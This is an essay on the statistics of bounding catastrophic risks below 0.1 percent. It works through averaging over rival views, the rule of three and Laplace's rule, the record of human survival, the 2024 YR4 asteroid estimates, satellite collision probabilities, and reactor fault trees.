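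However, the risks contributed by rival views add up, just as those from separate routes to extinction do. An author might give 2 percent weight to a view on which the risk is 2 percent, 0.5 percent weight to one on which it is 10 percent, and 0.1 percent weight to one on which it is 50 percent. Each weight is within the limit in the table, but together the three views contribute 0.14 percentage points, which is above the 0.1 percent bound.

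Other people's estimates can also serve as rival views. Alexander used a 2014 survey of AI researchers by Müller and Bostrom to estimate a roughly 4 percent chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence within a century. Anyone who says "below 0.1 percent" for the same event can give that estimate at most 2.5 percent weight. Saying "below one in a million" limits the weight to 1 in 40,000, which means being almost sure that the experts' answers are worthless.

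A bound is slightly easier to justify than an exact figure, but both require ruling out high figures, which is the hard part. If a rival view puts the risk at 10 percent, someone who claims it is below 0.1 percent needs odds of at least 99 to 1 against that view. Someone who claims it is exactly 0.05 percent needs at least 199 to 1, which is about one more bit of evidence. They also have to explain why the risk isn't 0.005 percent, which the bound doesn't require. But in an argument about whether a technology is too dangerous, few people will object that 0.05 percent is too high.

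Ruling out every higher figure is sometimes easy. A man who can see well over a thousand tickets in a raffle drum knows, without counting them, that his one ticket has less than a 0.1 percent chance of winning first prize. To get an exact figure, he would have to spend all afternoon counting. The engineer's bound would be as easy to justify as his if she had evidence that ruled out the higher figures as directly.

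### "I don't know" as a number

Averaging can produce strange results when someone's uncertainty spans a huge range of figures. In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that we live in a computer simulation that whoever runs it will switch off. The cosmologist says he has no idea. When the journalist insists on numbers, the cosmologist spreads his confidence evenly over a hundred powers of ten: 1 percent on a risk between 10^−100 and 10^−99, 1 percent on the next band up, and so on, ending with 1 percent on a risk between 10 and 100 percent.

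In the next headline, a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. He is furious because his middle estimate was 10^−50, but the journalist has averaged correctly. The top band contributes about 0.39 percentage points and the other 99 bands contribute 0.04 in total, which makes 0.43 percent. Although the cosmologist is 97 percent sure that the risk is below 0.1 percent, his overall probability of shutdown is more than four times that threshold.

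To bring his probability under the bound, he would have to cut the weight on the top band from 1 percent to about 0.14 percent. Changes to the bands near 10^−50 would make no practical difference.

The thought experiment's inventor believed that something had gone wrong. Suppose the cosmologist could remove the danger by pressing a button that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Averaging implies that he should press it, which seems mad. Averaging also appears to give more weight to dangers that nobody can disprove. The record of past asteroid impacts limits how dangerous asteroids can be, but no record rules out the shutdown of a simulation.

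One reply is that the cosmologist never really believed his own numbers. He gave a 1 percent chance to the risk being above 10 percent only because his even spread required it, and he would probably withdraw that on reflection. Another reply is that the useful finding is the expert's 1 percent chance that we are in serious danger, and that the sensible response is to check whether that 1 percent is justified. Neither reply is a reason to report the middle estimate instead of the average.

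His spread doesn't express pure ignorance either, because he chose to stop at 10^−100. If he had claimed to know even less by extending the same even spread down to 10^−1000, the average would have been 0.043 percent, which is under the 0.1 percent bound.

Satellite operators have met this problem with real data. When two objects are about to pass close to each other, the operators use tracking data to estimate the distance between them and calculate the probability of a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examined how the result depends on the quality of the data. Take two satellites whose estimated distance at the closest point is five times their combined radius. Using the standard formula:

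| Typical tracking error, in combined radii | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% |
| 3.5 | about 1.5% |
| 25 | about 0.08% |

The calculated probability of a collision is low when good tracking shows that the satellites will miss. It is also low when tracking is very bad, because the satellites could be almost anywhere and two small objects in a large space rarely meet. Aerospace researchers call the second effect probability dilution.

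Balch and colleagues concluded that operators shouldn't take such probabilities at face value. They recommended basing the decision to move a satellite on whether the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. A defender of personal probabilities can answer that 0.08 percent is a reasonable figure for someone who knows so little, and that better tracking would usually lower it. Both sides could agree that no one can tell from the figure alone whether the operators have evidence of a miss. One group at NASA allows for this partly by using a strict threshold. It treats any calculated probability above 0.044 percent as high risk, so it would treat 0.08 percent as a warning.

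### Lotteries, names and small targets

The most common objection to this caution is that extreme probabilities are ordinary, such as the chance that a given lottery ticket wins. Alexander accepted this and compared it to throwing darts. If only a millionth of the board is blue, even a bad player can be sure of missing the blue. He also showed how easily people misuse the idea. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency, so someone might have given Hillary Clinton a 1 in 150 million chance of winning the next election. But she was ahead in the polls, so the number of eligible people no longer mattered much.

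Most of the outcomes we can describe may involve no catastrophe, but this supports a low probability only if nothing makes the catastrophic outcomes more likely than the others. People who think a technology is dangerous usually believe that something does, for instance that competition pushes its makers to cut corners, so counting outcomes doesn't answer them.

Strong evidence is also more common than people think. Mark Xu uses his own name as an example in *Strong Evidence Is Common*. Before he introduces himself, the odds against a stranger being called Mark Xu are at least a million to 1. Afterwards, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence has that name on it. The introduction has multiplied the odds in favour of the name by 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence. Someone who needs 10 bits to reach 999 to 1 against a catastrophe might find this encouraging.

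Marcello Herreshoff, in a discussion of Xu's post, pointed out a limit to the comparison. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Then looking at licences can never make anyone more than 99.9 percent sure that the man is Mark Xu, because a thief's licence would look the same. The 24 bits take the name from almost impossible to very likely, but the next few bits are much harder to get. "He is an impostor" is a rival view like the ones in the table, and the licence can't rule it out. A bound on the probability of extinction has the same problem when every reassuring observation is one that people would also make shortly before a disaster.

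### Counting in percent

Alex Gordon-Brown, who has a background in finance and posts online as AGB, suspects that people avoid probabilities below 1 percent merely because they count in percent. For example, he often heard that nobody could be more than 99 percent sure that humanity won't last another billion years. If people normally counted in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent, he thinks they might use "one basis point" for something very unlikely. That is a hundred times less than 1 percent, and our choice of unit shouldn't change what we believe.

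One respondent denied that he was anchoring on percentages, and said that the burden of proof grows steadily as a probability approaches certainty. AGB was right to ask what calculation made 99 percent the point at which to become hesitant, since there is nothing special about 1 percent. But the averaging argument doesn't depend on the unit. If we give more than 5 percent weight to a rival view that the risk is 200 basis points, a bound of 10 basis points fails just as a bound of 0.1 percent does.

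AGB also argued that we can't avoid giving extreme probabilities to long conjunctions, which are claims that many things will all happen. Thirty heads in a row with a fair coin has a probability of about one in a billion. He thought surviving for a billion years was similar. If civilization has a 50 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, then 50 percent for the next 20,000, then 50 percent for the next 40,000, and so on, its chance of reaching a billion years is about 0.001 percent.

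Max Daniel replied with the example of a coin from his pocket. A fair coin has about a one in a billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row, but the probability for his coin depends mostly on the chance that it is heavily biased. If one pocket coin in 10,000 has two heads, the probability is at least 1 in 10,000, about 100,000 times higher than for a coin known to be fair. The respondent who had talked about the burden of proof added that human extinction next year is also a conjunction of billions of separate deaths, yet one event could cause them all. A long list of conditions makes an outcome extremely unlikely only if no common cause can satisfy the whole list.

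AGB answered this well by pointing out that surviving a billion years means surviving a million successive millennia, so humanity's chance of doing so is the product of its chances of getting through each one. If none of those chances is above 99.99 percent, the product is less than 1 in 10^43. Anyone who assigns these probabilities consistently must therefore put at least one of them below 0.01 percent or above 99.99 percent.

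This rules out any general ban on extreme probabilities, but it doesn't show which claims deserve them. AGB himself described a case where one might. If humanity had already survived 500,000 millennia, that record would be overwhelming evidence, against the rival views, that it lived in the kind of world where civilizations last. People could then be extremely confident about the next millennium, but we don't have that half-billion-year record.

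### Events without precedent

Brian Chau defended low probabilities more directly in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*. Many people who doubt every particular story about AI causing extinction still put the total risk at a few percent. Chau thought they were inferring from past bad events that a far larger, unprecedented one must have a probability of at least 1 or 5 percent, and he saw no reason for such a minimum.

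His first argument, a mathematical one, is that probabilities are often middling in small systems but tend to approach 0 or 1 in large ones. Twenty fair coins all land heads less than once in a million times, and 40 less than once in a trillion. He also gave a less obvious example. In a large enough random network, the chance that some route visits every point exactly once is close to 0 if there are too few links and close to 1 if there are enough, with only a narrow range of link numbers in between.

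The coins are independent, but nobody has shown that the causes of a catastrophe are. The network example is better, but it helps Chau less than he thought. Someone who doesn't know whether a network has enough links can't give an extreme probability that the route exists, even though the actual number of links makes the route either almost certain or almost impossible. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the network has enough links, her probability that the route exists is about 1 percent. Similarly, a technology might be either almost harmless or almost certain to kill everyone, and a person who gives the second possibility a 1 percent chance must put the risk at about 1 percent.

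Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, had replied that however large the system, a person's reasoning about it is a small system, which can easily fail. He said that he was a firm atheist, but would not put the chance that he was wrong as low as 10^−20. Chau answered that well-supported patterns should stand until somebody produces contrary evidence or a definite flaw, and that Nanda's argument suited theology better than machine learning. Chau has a point, since a general "I might be wrong" is not evidence for any particular danger. But 0.1 percent is far from 10^−20, and it takes far less self-doubt to break a bound at 0.1 percent.

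His second argument is that scientific and industrial revolutions have begun with rapid progress and then slowed down. Earlier ones had changed the world more than AI had when he wrote, yet none produced anything like superintelligence. One reader asked why *Homo sapiens* didn't count as a precedent, since it was cleverer than the other human species and "exterminated all of them", though whether our ancestors did so is an open question. Another reader, who put the risk at a few percent, said he reached that figure by adding up the risks from specific routes, such as someone deliberately building a destructive system. If so, he wasn't relying on the minimum that Chau attacked, and Chau would have to argue against the routes.

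The historical record is evidence, and the table shows how strong it would need to be. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that AI progress will continue to superintelligence, and puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent if it does and almost nothing if it doesn't. If the record of earlier revolutions counts 20 to 1 against continued progress, their probability of extinction falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, they would need evidence of 99 to 1, which past revolutions could supply only if they were numerous and very similar to this one.

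## Deriving the number from past records and measured physics

People most often call something safe because it has never gone wrong. Suppose a ferry company has made 3,000 crossings without a sinking. If each crossing has the same unknown probability of sinking, *p*, and the crossings are independent, the company can use that record to set an upper limit on *p*.

The chance of *n* clean crossings in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck, so we can set aside every value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5 percent chance. The limit is the value for which

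> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A 95 percent upper limit of 0.1 percent per trial therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, while a hundred clean trials give a limit of only 3 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*, so reaching 0.1 percent takes about 4,600 clean trials.

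This means that if the risk were at the limit, a clean record would turn up only one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the risk is below the limit. A run of 3,000 clean crossings is 20 times as likely if there is no risk as it is if the risk is 0.1 percent per crossing. The run is much stronger evidence against higher risks. With a 1 percent risk per crossing, the chance of 3,000 clean ones would be about 1 in 12 trillion. A long clean record is therefore very good evidence against views on which the risk is much higher, and ruling those out is the hardest part of defending a bound.

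### Laplace's rule

But a passenger about to board wants to know the probability that the next crossing will end in disaster. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for this in the eighteenth century. After *s* events in *n* trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no events so far, this is 1/(*n* + 2), so the probability falls to 0.1 percent after 998 crossings without a disaster, about a third as many as the rule of three requires.

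Laplace treated every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *n* clean trials, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who starts from the same prior will also be about 95 percent sure that *p* is below 3/*n*. The two rules are therefore consistent, since Laplace's gives the average of *p* and the rule of three gives a figure near the upper end of its plausible range.

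The problem with Laplace's rule is its prior. When *n* is zero, the formula gives 1/2, which would mean that a ship on its maiden voyage is as likely as not to sink. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1. It also starts at 1/2, but it gives about 1/(2*n*) after a long clean record and needs only 499 clean trials to reach 0.1 percent. With thousands of trials, the choice between these priors changes the answer by a factor of two, but with only three or four, the answer depends mostly on the prior.

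### What counts as another trial

Both rules assume that the trials are comparable and that the risk stays constant. If the ferry company buys a ship ten times the size, its crossings are not directly comparable to the previous 3,000.

New technologies violate both assumptions. Suppose someone wants to bound the chance that a technology causes human extinction by counting earlier inventions, none of which caused it. If she counts 3,000 of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent. If she decides that only five were dangerous enough to compare, the exact formula gives a limit of 45 percent, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 7. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the results disagree only because the reference classes differ.

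She might instead count uses of the technology itself. A million uses of an early version all share one design, so they aren't independent trials. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions would cause no failures in any of them until those conditions arose. The risk also changes if the makers keep increasing the technology's power, so safe uses of a weaker version don't establish that a more powerful one is safe.

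Some fields have better records. Reactor engineers can count years of operation and some accidents, and physicists worried about colliders looked to the collisions that cosmic rays have long caused in nature. Without such a record, anyone proposing an upper bound on the probability has to argue that past cases resemble the new one in relevant ways.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that technology has not made old records meaningless. It counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in under a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that kill 10 percent come about a tenth as often, or 0.2 percent a year.

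The author argues that a technology's newness alone can't justify a probability far above these rates, since none of the many technologies people have invented has caused such an event. Anyone who expects worse from a particular invention should look for features it shares with what has killed many people in the past, such as the ability to copy itself, as pathogens do, or to coordinate, as armies do. The author thinks that engineered pathogens and AI do share such features. This gives people specific features to debate when they choose a reference class, but it doesn't produce a probability.

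The probability also depends heavily on which event is being estimated. By the essay's figures, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, or about 18 percent over a century, so nobody could use this record to justify a probability "below 0.1 percent" for that event.

In the essay's data, the frequency of a catastrophe is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills. If that pattern continued to 100 percent, the probability of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000 per year. At that rate, we would expect 40 extinctions in 200,000 years, yet our species has survived at least that long. So either the pattern stops short of extinction, or the past few centuries have been far more dangerous than the millennia before them.

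### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's survival is the longest clean record that bears directly on extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper bound on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined, including unidentified ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*), the continuous version of the ferry formula. They then asked which rates would have made our survival very unlikely.

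The answer depends on when the record starts. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a find in Morocco, which may be more primitive, is about 315,000 years old. The record is longer still if it starts when our ancestors split from the Neanderthals, or when the genus *Homo* appeared. The table's limits per century are calculated from its limits per year.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | The same per century | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance | The same per century |
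|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.69% |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.44% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% |
| First *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

*Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years, which is not quite long enough to establish that natural extinction has a probability below 0.1 percent per century. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200,000 a year, or 0.15 percent per century. Counting from the first *Homo*, two million years ago, brings the limit well below 0.1 percent, but several human species died out during that time, so the longer record shows the survival of the genus and not of any one species.

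Other evidence suggests that the true rate is well below these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median of about 620,000 years between the first and last fossils of a human or near-human species. A species with a 50 percent chance of surviving that long would have an extinction risk of about 0.01 percent per century. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and even by a generous count, mass extinctions have occurred only once every 30 million years.

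By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. If each one wiped out humanity, the yearly risk would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit. But people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since the record began. Our ancestors lived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, so their survival is not evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The record for that danger starts in 1945, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7 percent a year for 81 years without a nuclear war. The record excludes probabilities above that limit, but the limit is not an estimate of the actual risk.

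Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based a different, rough estimate on President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. They concluded that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but admitted that the evidence is thin.

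The limit from past records is still useful for dangers that are partly natural, such as a new disease that starts in animals and spreads by air travel. Anyone who says that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times more dangerous than the worst the record allows.

### Can survivors learn from their survival?

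A species can examine its past only if it has survived, so its record will never include its own extinction, however dangerous its world. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes us underestimate the danger.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their limits. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its past, and they counted only the species that got that far. When the step can happen by chance at any time, the correction is small, raising the 1 in a million limit by a factor of at most about 1.2 and the 1 in 10 limit by a factor of less than 2.

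In a world where species typically last 1,000 years and need a million to develop science, a few will still develop it, but only because they were extraordinarily quick. Those few will look back on about 1,000 years of history, so a species that looks back on 200,000 years is very unlikely to live in such a world.

The correction becomes large only if science takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, so that no species can develop it much sooner. The paper considers this implausible because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups made that change over 100,000 years before others, its timing was not close to fixed.

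The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the record needs essentially no correction, because the worry about survivorship leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose geologists divide the past into ten eras and find that a giant impact happened in two of them. Suppose also that each impact had a 10 percent chance of ending all life. We want to know whether the chance of an impact was 20 percent or 50 percent per era.

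Without any correction for survivorship, the record favours the lower rate by 6.9 to 1. Worlds with few impacts are more likely to contain geologists, so geologists tend to find cleaner records than the true rate would produce. Allowing for this reduces the ratio to 5.04. But life had an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten eras at the lower rate and only a 60 percent chance at the higher one, so the fact that anyone is alive favours the lower rate by 1.365 to 1. Multiplying 5.04 by 1.365 gives 6.9 again.

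The cancellation is exact in this example. The chance that life survived the two impacts that happened is 0.9 × 0.9 whatever the rate of impacts, so this factor doesn't favor one rate over another.

If an event is certain to kill everyone, all survivors have a record without one, so a clean record gives survivors no evidence about the event's probability once they take their survival for granted. The only evidence is the fact that they survived, which is what the rule of three uses.

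The remaining dispute is whether we may count our survival as evidence, given that we could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives when fifty marksmen fire at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they had meant to miss. Thomas's position follows from the ordinary Bayesian view that people should respond to the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had any other. Anyone who rejects that view for human survival needs to explain why the prisoner's case is different. For *Homo sapiens*, the practical difference is modest, since the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think plausible changes their limits by no more than a factor of two.

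### An asteroid that looked more dangerous before it looked safe

Scientists can measure some hazards directly and calculate their paths. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, though not humanity. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) shows that the probability of an impact on 22 December 2032 rose steadily until it passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025.

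The estimated impact probability kept rising until 18 February, when it peaked at 3.1 percent, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). This was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5 percent a day later, and to 0.28 percent after the next night's observations. On 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 0.004 percent. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8 percent and fell to 0.001 percent.

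In early February, before the peak, ESA said that the impact probability would first rise and then fall if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. This pattern occurs because a few nights of observations fit many slightly different orbits, which spread out into a long strip of possible positions by 2032. The impact probability is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers. More observations shorten the strip, so the Earth covers a larger share of it as long as the Earth is still inside. Once the Earth lies outside the strip, the probability drops sharply.

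A simplified calculation reproduces this. Suppose the best estimate is always that an asteroid will miss the Earth's centre by 100,000 km, that errors along the strip follow a normal distribution, and that the Earth is a target 12,800 km wide. (This ignores the pull of the Earth's gravity.)

| Typical error in the predicted position | Impact probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 300,000 km | 1.6% |
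| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 30,000 km | 0.07% |

The probability peaks when the typical error equals the predicted miss distance. The asteroid and the best estimate of where it will pass are the same in every row.

A 3.1 percent impact probability already accounts for the likelihood that it will later fall, so astronomers have no reason to lower it in advance. Out of 1,000 asteroids with that rating, about 969 should drop to zero and about 31 should climb to 100 percent, which makes the average 3.1 percent. ESA's *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) explains that the risk for an asteroid on a definite collision course would keep growing. If astronomers lowered all 1,000 ratings to 0.1 percent in advance, they would be predicting one impact when they should expect about 31.

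Past impacts offer a check on how often such alarms should happen. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. If one in a hundred asteroids rated at 1 percent hits, such ratings should occur about once every 50 years.

A lunar impact took longer to rule out. Its probability rose from 0.8 percent in February 2025 to about 4 percent before the asteroid became too faint to follow from the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers needed to check the 4 percent figure. Along one axis of a map centred on the Earth, the 2025 data put the asteroid at 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if its true position lay between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A normal distribution with that centre and spread has 4.2 percent of its area in that band,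 close to the 4.3 percent that NASA (2026) quoted.

In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid again, and three groups measured its position separately and agreed closely. The new estimate was 280,610 km, give or take 720 km, which puts the lunar band about 28 standard errors away. NASA stressed that the orbit had not shifted and only the precision had improved. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the Webb data rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

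de Wit and colleagues also imagined a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit. Telescopes on the ground would have lost it in early February 2025, while its probability of hitting the Earth was above 1 percent. Without a space telescope, it would have kept that rating long afterwards, only because nobody could see where it was going.

### A low number from poor data

Lack of data left the imaginary asteroid's probability too high for comfort. Lack of data can also produce a probability that looks reassuringly low, as in the satellite collisions that Balch and colleagues studied. This is clearest when tracking predicts a direct hit.

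Treat two satellites as discs that collide if their centres pass within *R* metres of each other, where *R* is the sum of their radii. If the predicted distance is zero, and the errors in two perpendicular directions are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*, then

> probability of collision = 1 − exp(−*R*²/2*σ*²)

With *R* = 10 m and *σ* = 100 m, the exponent is −100/20,000, and the probability is 0.5 percent. With *σ* = 1 km, it is 0.005 percent. The prediction is equally bad in both cases, but an operator whose tracking is ten times worse gets a probability a hundred times lower and can report being 99.995 percent sure that the satellites are safe.

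A predicted direct hit is the most alarming result tracking can produce, so with errors of 1 km, no observation could have raised the probability above 0.005 percent. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal, and they can grow to kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

A strict threshold helps only while the tracking is fairly good. Balch and colleagues calculated how often the NASA group's limit of 0.044 percent would catch two satellites that were on course for a head-on collision. For a combined radius of 10 m, it would flag 91 percent of such cases when the tracking error is 100 m, 65 percent when it is 200 m, and none when it exceeds about 340 m.

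The tracking data may be strong evidence of danger even though the probability of a collision is only 0.005 percent. Suppose that before any tracking, the satellites could have passed each other anywhere in an area 100 km by 100 km. The chance of a collision was then about 3 in 100 million. Tracking that predicts a direct hit, even with a 1 km error, multiplies that chance by about 1,600, but the result is still far below 0.1 percent.

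### False confidence

Balch and colleagues traced the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. Someone who knows very little might prefer to give both a low probability, but the rule doesn't allow it.

They generalized this result as the false confidence theorem. When an analyst uses data to spread probability smoothly over the possible values of an unknown quantity, there is always a false statement about that quantity to which the analyst will assign at least 99.9 percent probability in at least 99 percent of repetitions of the measurement. The same is true for any other two percentages below 100, though the false statement may differ.

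To prove this, we draw a small region around the true value. Because the analyst's probability is spread smoothly, we can choose an upper limit on its density that holds in at least 99 percent of repetitions. We make the region small enough that, even at this limit, it contains no more than 0.1 percent of the probability. In those repetitions, the analyst therefore assigns at least 99.9 percent probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region. The proof works for any amount of data, because better data only require a smaller region.

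The authors concluded that it is generally unsafe to assign a probability to something that is already fixed but unknown. They distinguished this uncertainty from real randomness. If two satellites are on course to collide, a random push from a faulty thruster probably makes them safer because it changes where they go, while noisier tracking changes only the estimate of where they will go.

A forum post, *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, presented the theorem as a serious problem for people who reason with personal probabilities, and several readers defended Bayesian methods in reply. One compared the theorem, which lets someone who knows the answer choose the false statement, to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, even though it landed inside.

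This reply works better against the theorem than against the satellite example. The size of the satellites fixes the collision region before the event, and that region is tiny compared with the tracking errors. Balch and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't show which statements matter in practice, and say that analysts have to check case by case.

Other readers defended the low number itself, because two satellites picked at random hardly ever collide. In their view, poor data keep the operator from finding out about the rare collision that is coming, but don't make a collision less likely.

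The two sides judge the method by different standards. Imagine 20,000 encounters, each with a predicted direct hit and a 1 km error. If the formula's assumptions hold, about one will end in a collision. An operator who calls every encounter 99.995 percent safe is calibrated, which is what a Bayesian asks for, but has also rated the one pair that collides as safe. Balch and colleagues want a method that limits how often such collisions go unnoticed.

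Their remedy, moving a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty overlap, caps the collision rate at a level the operator chooses. But one Bayesian reader pointed out that when tracking is poor, nearly all the manoeuvres are unnecessary. A Bayesian can reach a similar policy by considering what a collision would destroy. If the satellite is valuable, the operator may find it worth moving at a collision probability of 0.005 percent, or worth paying for better tracking first.

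A reader in the same discussion imagined a control room where the instruments give a 70 percent chance that two satellites are safe. A colleague insists the chance is 99.9 percent, because satellites rarely collide, and is fired. He has ignored the measurements, although his figure sounds as if it came from a more precise one.

We can tell the two kinds of low number apart by asking what figure the same method would have produced if the disaster had been about to happen. For the satellites with 1 km errors, it would have produced 0.005 percent at most, so the figure would have been low either way. The same test applies to a claim that a new technology's risk is "below 0.1 percent". If nothing the investigators could have observed would have pushed their figure above 0.1 percent, the bound comes from their prior, and they have to defend it as a prior.

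## Building the number from a chain of steps

A new reactor design has no accident record, but engineers know how often valves stick and pumps lose power. They can break a possible disaster into small failures like these, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates into a probability for the disaster. Risk analysts have done this for reactors, and many writers on AI do it more loosely.

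An event tree starts from one mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next. It branches wherever something can work or fail, such as the emergency pumps or the containment building. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through what could have caused it, joining the causes with "and" gates and "or" gates. If a reactor has two pumps and needs only one, cooling stops only if both fail, so their failures meet at an "and" gate. If both pumps run off the same power line, cooling also stops if the line fails, so an "or" gate joins the line's failure to the failure of both pumps.

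The analyst finds the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. She then adds up the probabilities of the paths, just as with separate routes to extinction.

Multiplying a few ordinary probabilities can produce a very small one. Suppose a technology causes a catastrophe only if it has a dangerous flaw, testers miss the flaw, and nobody stops the harm in time. An analyst who gives each step a probability of 10 percent gets 0.1 percent for the catastrophe.

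But the later steps may become more likely once the first has happened. A flaw that got past the designers is probably unusual, so testers might miss it 40 percent of the time. A flaw that testers also missed may be hard to understand, so the people trying to stop the harm might fail half the time. The answer is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 percent, twenty times higher.

If the analyst knows only that each of the three events has a 10 percent chance when taken alone, the chance of all three could be anything from 0 to 10 percent. It is 10 percent if they always occur together. So she has justified an upper bound of 10 percent, and to lower it she needs evidence about how the events depend on each other.

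A disaster can't be more probable than a step it requires. So if every route to disaster includes the same step, and she can show that this step has a probability below 0.1 percent, she doesn't need figures for the other steps.

### Backups that fail together

Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

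Now suppose 5 percent of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel. These shared failures happen in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of uses, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add about one in a million, so the plant loses both generators about 50 times as often as the simple multiplication implied.

If the flood also reaches a third generator, adding it still leaves the risk at about 50 in a million, although it would seem to cut the risk to one in a billion. Beyond a certain number of generators, the estimate depends almost entirely on the 5 percent, which is usually the figure with the least data behind it.

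### The Reactor Safety Study

Before anyone had built such trees for a whole reactor, officials asked experts to guess. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the accident's probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

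The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the probability that a reactor's core would melt. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the three-year project. His team traced the ways a meltdown could happen and put the total probability at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

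At the time, commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could only show that the risk was below about 1.5 percent per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, so the team had to rely on the trees to justify the difference.

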